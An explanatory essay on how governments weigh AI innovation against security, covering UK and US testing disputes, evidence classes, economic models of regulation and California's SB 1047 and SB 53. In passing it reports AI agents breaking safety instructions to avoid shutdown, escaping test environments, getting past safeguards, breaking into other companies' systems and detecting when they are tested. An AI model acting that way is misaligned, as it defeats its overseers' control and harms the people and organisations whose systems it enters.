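# Innovation and Security in International AI Governance: How Policymakers Weigh Observable and Speculative Risks

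## Innovation, security and the evidence for each risk

International AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, institutions and voluntary promises that governments use to try to gain the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its dangers. Some of those dangers have already hurt people, some have been seen only in tests, and others are so far supported only by forecasts and arguments. Governments have limited money, staff and political attention, so they have to decide how much to devote to each danger, and how much useful technology to delay or give up for protection.

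In a typical case, a company is about to release a new AI model that may help chemists find medicines faster but may also help criminals break into computer networks. The government can require safety tests before the release, or it can let the release go ahead and respond if problems arise.

British politicians debated this choice in late 2026. In November, a cross-party group of MPs argued for binding rules in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of safety evidence before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, but it is not a regulator and gets early access only if developers cooperate. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI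 testing* (2026), he argued that the most advanced development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) reports Reynolds's view that legislation by itself would not remove the dangers.

The United States has preferred voluntary testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a voluntary White House framework of August 2026 for measuring how well advanced models can hack. Voluntary access can also end quickly. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relays a Telegraph report, the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, and dropped the request by October.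 The MPs can point out that the institute's access depended on a decision in Washington, and Reynolds can reply that a British statute would not have given Britain control over that decision.

### The main terms

The models in dispute are general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), uses this term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. This is awkward for legislators, because a rule for "frontier models" applies to a different set of products each year.

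The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Users can adapt it to a local language, keep sensitive data on their own machines and go on using it whatever the developer later decides. But the developer cannot recall it, and other people can strip out its safeguards. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), forty scientists and other experts rate a developer's ability to limit misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none". For proprietary models, whose weights the company keeps to itself, they rate it as the maximum possible but still insufficient. So if a government first tests an open-weight model after its release, it may discover a problem and have no way to withdraw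 the model.

Innovation in this debate includes the spread and use of a technology as well as its invention. The UN panel's members describe a sequence from the technology to access, adoption by firms and public services, diffusion across the economy, and finally economic results. A rule can affect any of these stages. For instance, compulsory testing before release delays access, while a heavy legal burden on hospitals that use AI would slow adoption without affecting the laboratories. A rule's harm to innovation is whatever products, investment, research or benefits people lose, or get later, because of it.

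Safety broadly means protection from harm, including the errors and unfair treatment that AI can cause in ordinary use. Security is narrower and concerns danger from attack, weapons, hostile states or loss of human control over AI. A hospital chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is a safety problem, while a chatbot that helps someone shut down the hospital's network is both a safety and a security problem. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside everyday unreliability. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 grouped it with misuse and cybersecurity as "safety risks".

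### The evidence dilemma

Most regulated products are stable enough to study, but AI models change faster than researchers can collect evidence about their effects. This problem is called the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The UN panel's members described the problem slightly differently in July 2026. In their summary, they wrote that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but that it may arrive too late to be useful. In their chapter on governance, they added the alternative of deciding now on insufficient scientific grounds. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, they did not explain what might go wrong if a government did so. When the United Nations (2026) announced the panel's findings, it mentioned only the danger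 that evidence may come too late.

The difference is small and does not suggest a disagreement, since Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and the panel cites his earlier report for the dilemma. But the second wording more readily supports action. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, concluded at the launch that governments should act, telling them "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That advice is his own, because the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

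Neither wording fully fits the British dispute. Reynolds objects that a small market which legislates alone may lose access, and that objection would stand even if the evidence about risk were perfect. Compulsory testing is also an unusual kind of early action, because the tests produce evidence. A government that requires them partly avoids the dilemma but accepts some delay. How worthwhile that is depends on how much the tests can reveal. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

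### Three classes of evidence

People who write about AI policy often divide risks into known and speculative ones. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), counts misuse as a known risk because nobody seriously disputes that some people will misuse AI. But the evidence differs greatly from one kind of misuse to another. Fraudsters have already used AI to defraud people. The fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon rests on what models can do in tests, and specialists still disagree about whether lack of knowledge is the main obstacle for such a person.

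The evidence is better divided into three classes. The first is recorded harm, which covers observable risks, meaning those where people have already suffered harm and someone has documented it. The second is demonstrated capability, where an AI system has done something dangerous in a test but nobody has recorded harm from it. The third covers the remaining risks, which rest on forecast or argument. These are usually called "speculative", which describes the kind of support they have and does not mean that they are unreal.

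| Risk | Class in late 2026 | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and fake intimate images | Recorded harm | Well-documented cases, little systematic data on how common they are | Bengio and colleagues |
| Harmful answers to vulnerable users | Recorded harm | Severe mental health incidents, some fatal, with links to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs | United Nations |
| AI-assisted hacking | Recorded harm | Data theft and extortion with the help of a commercial model | Boulanin and colleagues |
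| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Demonstrated capability | Models supply expert-level laboratory instructions; the practical help to an attacker is uncertain | Bengio and colleagues |
| Mass political persuasion | Demonstrated capability | Chatbots shift voters' attitudes in experiments; a few real cases, whose effect is in dispute | United Nations |
| AI agents that break their instructions | Demonstrated capability, now passing into recorded incidents | Laboratory systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown; agents have since entered government systems | United Nations; Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
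| Large-scale job loss | Forecast or argument | Economists disagree, and early data differ between countries | United Nations |
| Loss of human control over AI | Forecast or argument | Systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities; the case rests on where trends may lead | Bengio and colleagues |

Any such table goes out of date as evidence accumulates. In the first half of 2025, a careful author could still have listed AI-assisted hacking among the risks with only partial evidence. That August, the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threatening notes. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could state that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI. The evidence for disobedience by agents (AI systems that plan and act by themselves, with tools such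 as a web browser) now seems to be growing in the same way. The evidence on biological weapons is still partial, as the UN panel's members find that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs but call the actual extent of the danger poorly understood.

Whether a risk is classed as observable or speculative also depends on who keeps records. The panel's members point out that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. A harm that is common in East Africa may therefore go uncounted and look speculative to policymakers in Geneva.

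How well people can document a risk is separate from how severe it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-aided fraud costs a country £1 billion every year, and that each year also brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI disaster costing £1 trillion. The average yearly loss is £1 billion in both cases. Analysts can check the fraud figure against police and bank records, but they have nothing comparable for checking the chance of disaster. If the true chance is one in a hundred thousand, the average yearly loss from disasters drops to £10 million. Forecasts of catastrophe divide people sharply because the severity is easy to state, but the expected loss depends almost entirely on a probability that no one can measure. The size of a possible loss is a reason to investigate the risk, but it isn't evidence that the loss is likely.

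Boulanin and colleagues consulted experts between 2022 and 2025 and found that they argued mainly about severity when discussing misuse, but about both severity and likelihood when discussing accidents and broad social disruption. AI researchers tended to stress what a new model makes possible, while specialists in biological weapons tended to reply that an attacker also needs intent, money and skill.

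### How innovation and security affect each other

A testing requirement can put innovation and security in conflict. Testing takes time and staff, so a patient may wait longer for a treatment and, in the British case, a developer might launch elsewhere.

Innovation and security can also support each other. A model that finds flaws in software lets a defender repair them before an attacker exploits them. The UN panel's members report that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 while using advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before. Attackers can use the same capability to find those flaws, and the MPs on the British committee add that discovering a flaw protects a service only if its operators can install the fix.

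Trust is the other link between innovation and security, and politicians rely heavily on it. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back adoption. The British MPs go further, arguing that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. They think recent incidents, in which agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards, have already damaged that trust. In testimony published by UK Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, similarly said that Britain will capture the opportunity of AI only if people adopt it with trust, and that people "too often" treat innovation and safety as a trade-off.

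The strong version of this claim is doubtful. More than a billion people were using conversational AI every week by mid-2026, according to the UN panel, during a run of well-publicised failures. The panel also lists other obstacles to adoption, such as high initial costs, uncertain returns and the difficulty of finding a good use. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe risks little, but a hospital or bank that hands work to an AI system is responsible for the result, and may well wait until somebody independent has checked the system.

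### The evidence for benefits

The case for innovation rests on the same mix of evidence as the case for caution. Some benefits are documented. AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. In India, health workers have used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and have saved thousands from preventable blindness. The UN panel, which reports both cases, notes that the Indian programme relied on an existing care network that could treat the patients identified by the screening. Other benefits are closer to demonstrated capability, such as automated chemistry laboratories that have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold.

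The largest numbers are forecasts. The British MPs cite estimates by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. They translate this into "up to" £38 billion of extra output each year, which reflects the top of the range; the same calculation gives about £12 billion at the bottom. Worldwide forecasts differ far more. The UN panel's members list one estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, another that it will raise output by 5% to 7%, and a scenario of full automation in which output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply.

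Medicines that a new frontier model might help discover are also speculative until someone has made one, although AlphaFold's record gives some reason to expect them. A minister who demands recorded harm before imposing a test, but cites forecast growth as the reason not to impose it, holds evidence of risk to a higher standard than evidence of benefit.

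## Economic models of acting early and of waiting

A policymaker who wants to judge risks and benefits by the same standard can start from expected value, which is the size of a possible result multiplied by its probability. If a harm of size H has a yearly probability p, and a rule removes a share r of that probability at a yearly cost C, the rule is worth adopting by this standard when p × r × H is greater than C.

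Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing rule costs a country $2 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a $1,000 billion disaster. The rule's expected yearly benefit is $500 billion times the chance of disaster without it, so the rule is worth its cost if that chance exceeds 2/500, or 0.4%. The government can therefore decide without an exact estimate, as long as it knows whether the chance is above or below 0.4%.

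Suppose the government thinks there is a 90% chance that the danger isn't real and expects to find out within a year. If it can repeal the rule, a false alarm costs $2 billion. If it can't, perhaps because a treaty requires the rule, a false alarm costs another $40 billion over the following years. If the danger is real, the government will want to keep the rule anyway, so being unable to repeal it adds no cost. The expected extra cost is therefore 90% of $40 billion, or $36 billion. This raises the average cost of acting now to $38 billion and the break-even chance to 38/500, or 7.6%.

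That threshold is 19 times the earlier figure, and hardly any danger could meet it. The government gives the danger a 10% chance of being real, so for the overall chance of it striking this year to reach 7.6%, a real danger would need about a 76% chance of striking within the year.

A reversible rule therefore needs much weaker evidence than a permanent one. Most rules fall between the two. If the legislature is 75% likely to repeal a rule that has proved pointless, the expected waste drops to $9 billion and the break-even chance to 2.2%. A minister who is unsure about a risk may gain more by adding an expiry date to the rule than by commissioning another study.

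### Option value and irreversibility

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the classic treatment, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a wilderness that a developer wants to build on. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness in future, and nobody can restore it after construction. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should give preservation extra weight, even if the planner does not dislike risk.

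Another invented example shows where the extra weight comes from. A dam would earn $100 million but destroy a valley that is equally likely to be worth nothing or $180 million. The valley is worth $90 million on average, so building now gains an average of $10 million. Suppose a year's study would settle the valley's value, but the delay would reduce the dam's earnings by $5 million. A planner who waits will build only if the valley proves worthless, which gives an even chance of gaining $95 million or nothing. The average gain from waiting is therefore $47.5 million, nearly five times the gain from building now.

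The benefit of waiting depends on the research done during the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A government that delays an AI model for a year and does no research in that year loses a year of the model's benefits without using the time to learn about its risks.

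People who favour caution about AI can use this argument directly. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so a government that allows its release cannot later choose to prevent it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should make radical efforts to keep their options open if AI that transforms society is possible. They assume that it is possible and do not defend the assumption.

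The same argument supports people who want to hold off on rules. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) lists sunk investments (money that nobody can get back) among irreversible changes, alongside global warming and damage to ecosystems. A company that has built a compliance department cannot recover the money if the government drops the rule. A laboratory that has moved abroad may not return, and patients may die waiting for a medicine. Economists who study pollution have met the same conflict, since both emissions and spending on equipment to reduce them can be irreversible. They found no simple rule about which should take priority.

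A complete calculation counts the irreversible effects of both AI and regulation, and the testing example can include both. If a year without the rule lets developers publish models that nobody can recall, and this loses an average of $30 billion in future protection, acting now costs a net $8 billion instead of $38 billion. The break-even chance then falls from 7.6% to 1.6%.

### The precautionary principle and the worst case

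Calculating expected value requires a probability, and for some AI risks nobody has a good estimate. The precautionary principle is a way to act without one. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest because it rules out only one reason for delay and still takes expense into account. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove first that it is safe.

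Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that releasing a model will either gain a country $100 billion or lose it $1 trillion, and that holding the model back will either cost nothing or forgo $50 billion. Under maximin, the country should hold the model back, because forgoing $50 billion is better than losing $1 trillion. The usual objection is that the rule gives the same result whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in ten million.

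Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has criticised both the precautionary principle and the maximin rule, but accepted limited uses of them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle paralyses governments, because regulation creates risks too, so the principle also forbids regulation. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the maximin rule a bad general guide for regulators, but thought it could make sense where the worst outcome is catastrophic and officials cannot assign probabilities. Even then, he worried about cases where removing the danger would also remove very large gains.

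That worry is serious for AI because, if a withheld model would have found a treatment during a pandemic, the worst outcome of withholding it is also a catastrophe, and maximin no longer gives a clear answer. Sunstein's conditions are therefore easier to meet for a safeguard that sacrifices little. Officials can justify a few weeks of compulsory testing by the worst case alone, but supporters of a long ban on advanced models, which may sacrifice a great deal, also need some estimate of how likely the disaster is.

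### Slower adoption while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds the option-value argument into a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster happens at an unknown date and damages every sector using the technology at that time, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability, on the grounds that a more capable system does more harm when misused.

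Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the chance that one will ever come. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology when its extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. The sectors with the least potential for harm switch first, and adoption eventually speeds up as the estimated chance of disaster falls.

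In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot abandon it. The old technology grows by 2% a year. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster growth in a technology justifies slower adoption only where the potential damage exceeds what the technology produces. One reason is that the potential damage also grows faster. The other is that most of the benefit from a fast-growing technology lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it, while an irreversible disaster could destroy all of it. In sectors with smaller potential damage, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

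The long delays in the example also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out exactly as productive as the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost no output in the early years. With growth of 2.6%, no sector switches for roughly the first 18 years under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula. If AI is already much more productive than the alternative in some sectors, waiting sacrifices more output from the start and the best adoption path is faster. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution, and note that faster adoption can become the best course if regulation prevents misuse.

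In the model, governments also have a reason to intervene, because a firm counts only the damage it will suffer itself and so adopts the technology too early. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy. The government can correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. If it can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until enough years have passed without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this with the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on "high risk" uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

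### Learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed however few people use it. The economist Joshua Gans objects to this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the technology.

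His model has two periods. In the first, a government chooses how widely to allow AI. If AI is harmful, wider use makes the government more likely to notice. In the second period, the government decides again with whatever it has learned. The best first choice depends on whether the government can reverse it later.

In a hypothetical example, AI at full scale yields $100 billion per period and, if it is harmful, also does $400 billion of damage per period. A government that can never learn whether AI is harmful should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. But if one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, the government can stop after that period if necessary. At a 40% chance of harm, it loses $60 billion on average in the first period. In the second, it has a 60% chance of gaining $100 billion, for an average gain of $60 billion, which offsets the loss. The chance to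 learn therefore raises the acceptable risk from 25% to 40% and speeds up adoption.

If the government cannot reverse its choice, learning by doing makes that choice more moderate, whether it would otherwise allow AI everywhere or refuse it altogether. At a 20% chance of harm, a government that expects to learn should begin at about two-thirds of full scale, whereas one that expects to learn nothing would allow AI everywhere. At 28%, a government that would otherwise refuse AI should still try it at a little over two-fifths of full scale if it expects to learn. Gans found that only lab learning combined with irreversible adoption gives a simple case for delay, and only for a government that would otherwise have gone ahead.

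Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, states that learning by doing turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That claim is too strong, because the optimistic government still slows down in the irreversible case.

The kind of learning that suits AI depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way in a test and in the world, such as drugs and building materials. He expects them to work less well where AI changes how people behave. A laboratory test can't show whether chatbots will discourage pupils over several years, and a new social media algorithm may look harmless until millions of people use it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which also supports his view.

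Learning by doing is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, though. In Gans's model, society discovers a harm by suffering one period of damage, after which the government steps in. If the harm is an engineered epidemic, society would discover it only through the disaster itself. Gans says he is mainly concerned with more familiar harms, such as misinformation, job losses and threats to cybersecurity. For those, the argument is persuasive where governments can act on what they learn.

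He also mentions that countries can learn from each other's experience with AI, so each has a reason to let others go first, and the world may experiment too little. The models in this debate mostly assume a single government with no rival, which leaves out both such problems and any race between states.

Two other groups of economists have looked for policies that work without settling the dispute. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator either allow an algorithm's immediate release or require a controlled trial, then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes.

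Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both through use and through the passage of time. They propose a speed limit that caps how far a company can scale up its technology in each period, and that the regulator adjusts as public evidence comes in. The company probably knows more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The limit stops it from going too fast but lets it go slower. If it does go slower, it has probably seen something worrying, which should worry society at least as much. They prove that this policy has the best worst-case result over everything the company might know or want.

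This is a narrow maximin rule. The regulator assumes the worst only about the company's knowledge and motives, and still sets the cap using its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be for AI. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, and that any policy action may still be some way off.

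### Growth against the risk of extinction

The harms in these models are large but survivable. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considered the extreme case in which AI greatly speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked whether people should accept another year of advanced AI if each year raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction.

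Economists estimate the value of a year of life from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. In the United States it is around $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything costs about 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so the society in the model continues with AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and the society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The example shows that the right choice can switch from decades of AI to none at all within a range of risks that experts cannot rule out.

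If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the society should keep running it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, so the society should run AI for 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three.

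If each doubling of consumption instead adds half as much well-being as the one before, the society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. This corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 in the logarithmic case.

Jones then tried a version in which society takes a single gamble at the start. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that society should accept if AI raises growth to 10% a year, if it makes consumption unlimited, and if it both raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100.

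| Coefficient | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (extra consumption loses value slowly) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 (loses value fast) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Source: Jones

With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth adds little to well-being. On that version's scale, an average American's well-being is 6 today and the maximum is 7, so the possible gain of 1 justifies only a small risk of losing the 6. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because they are the same kind of good as the lives at risk, and the acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29%. The prospect of AI curing diseases is therefore a far better argument for taking risks than the prospect of wealth, if the cures are actually achieved.

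Jones notes that poor people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to accept risk to get it. This would complicate international governance, because a poor country and a rich one could agree completely about the danger and still want different rules. If either risked human extinction, it would also impose that risk on everyone else.

He also lists reasons why the model's estimates of acceptable risk may be too high. The model leaves out safety research, and such research might make it worth waiting until the danger is lower. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse.

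### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later took the development of AI for granted and asked how much people should pay to make it safer. He started from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a death rate of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

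The full model also accounts for how well spending reduces the risk. In the main case, there is a 1% risk ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculated that the best course is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if people give some weight to future generations.

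He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending would have done little to reduce it.

How fast extra consumption loses its value matters much less here than in the earlier paper. Jones kept the coefficient for this rate at 2 throughout. Solving his equation again with the same value of life gives about 18% of output for a coefficient of 1 and 14% for a coefficient of 3. In the earlier paper, the coefficient determined how much the wealth from AI was worth. This model assumes that AI will arrive anyway, so that wealth is no longer at stake.

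The percentages look too high, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch appears to come from the units, because the equations measure spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year's.

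The simpler calculation is more reliable. Spending 1% of output a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the spending would have to remove about a twelfth of it. Whether safety spending can do this is an open question, and Jones assumes a level of effectiveness rather than measuring it.

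Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without appealing to the interests of distant generations. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, even unlikely catastrophes justify very large safety spending, and people would sometimes prefer not to develop the technology at all. But agreement among such models is weak evidence about the danger, because each takes the chance of catastrophe as an input.

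### Where the probabilities come from

Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%, and doubled that figure to allow for lesser disasters. Jones invented the yearly risks in his first paper and chose a range for the second. When he widened that range to 0–10%, average optimal spending rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of output. The results depend on the chosen range, and even ten million runs of the model cannot make that range more accurate.

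The models are useful for showing which facts would change a decision. To apply Gans's model, a government should ask whether it could still withdraw a system after two years of use, and whether a laboratory would detect the harm it fears. To apply Jones's, it should ask whether AI is likely to lengthen lives or only raise incomes, and how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Researchers can investigate most of these questions now, separately for each kind of AI system, even though the chance of a catastrophe is unknown.

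## The dispute over how much evidence a rule should need

Legislators have to vote without knowing the probabilities that go into such models, so they must decide how much evidence is enough. California has debated this more openly than most places. Its legislature passed one bill on the dangers of frontier models in 2024 and another in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, partly for lack of evidence, and signed the second. Ten months after he signed it, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and the new law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

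### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by very large models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill targeted models that would cost at least $100 million in computing power to train and were more advanced than any that yet existed. Developers would have had to put safeguards in place before training. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if one of those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

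Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). But he would not accept a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he did not explain what such an analysis would have to show. A "trajectory" is where a technology is heading, so this standard requires less than recorded harm but more than a plausible scenario.

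His other objections had little to do with the amount of evidence. He thought a rule for only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that these criticisms conflicted with each other, and denied that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence.

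Newsom's position is clearer from his actions that month than from what he wrote. In the 30 days before the veto, he signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI. He approved binding rules for documented harms but referred catastrophic risks to a committee of experts.

### The expert report

Newsom asked the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead the work. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but they rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They would also admit historical comparisons, simulations, theoretical predictions and tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon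 explode to predict that it would do great harm.

That example is easier than the AI case because physicists had a tested theory of what a bomb would do, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a much more capable AI model will behave. A forecast that people will lose control of AI may count as evidence, but it deserves less confidence than a forecast of an explosion.

Bommasani and colleagues also described how the evidence had changed in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and the company expected its models soon to be able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that one of its models had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. These are all demonstrated capabilities,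 and much of the information came from the companies themselves. Newsom could reasonably ask for more evidence before imposing a heavy rule, but he could no longer say that catastrophic risk had no empirical support.

The report advised a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know most about their own models, so they should disclose what they know, and others should be able to check it independently. Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, a system for reporting incidents, and thresholds that officials can revise as the technology changes.

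### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's next bill followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The statute is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

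- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Legislators excluded information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion writes the concept of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools, into the law.

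A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set a standard for how good these measures must be. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on such risks if they report a danger.

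| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At least $100 million in computing cost | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Duties before training | Safeguards and a way to shut the model down | None specific to training |
| Independent audits | Every year | None; developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
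| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Most of the table's details on SB 1047 come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison of the two bills. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53.

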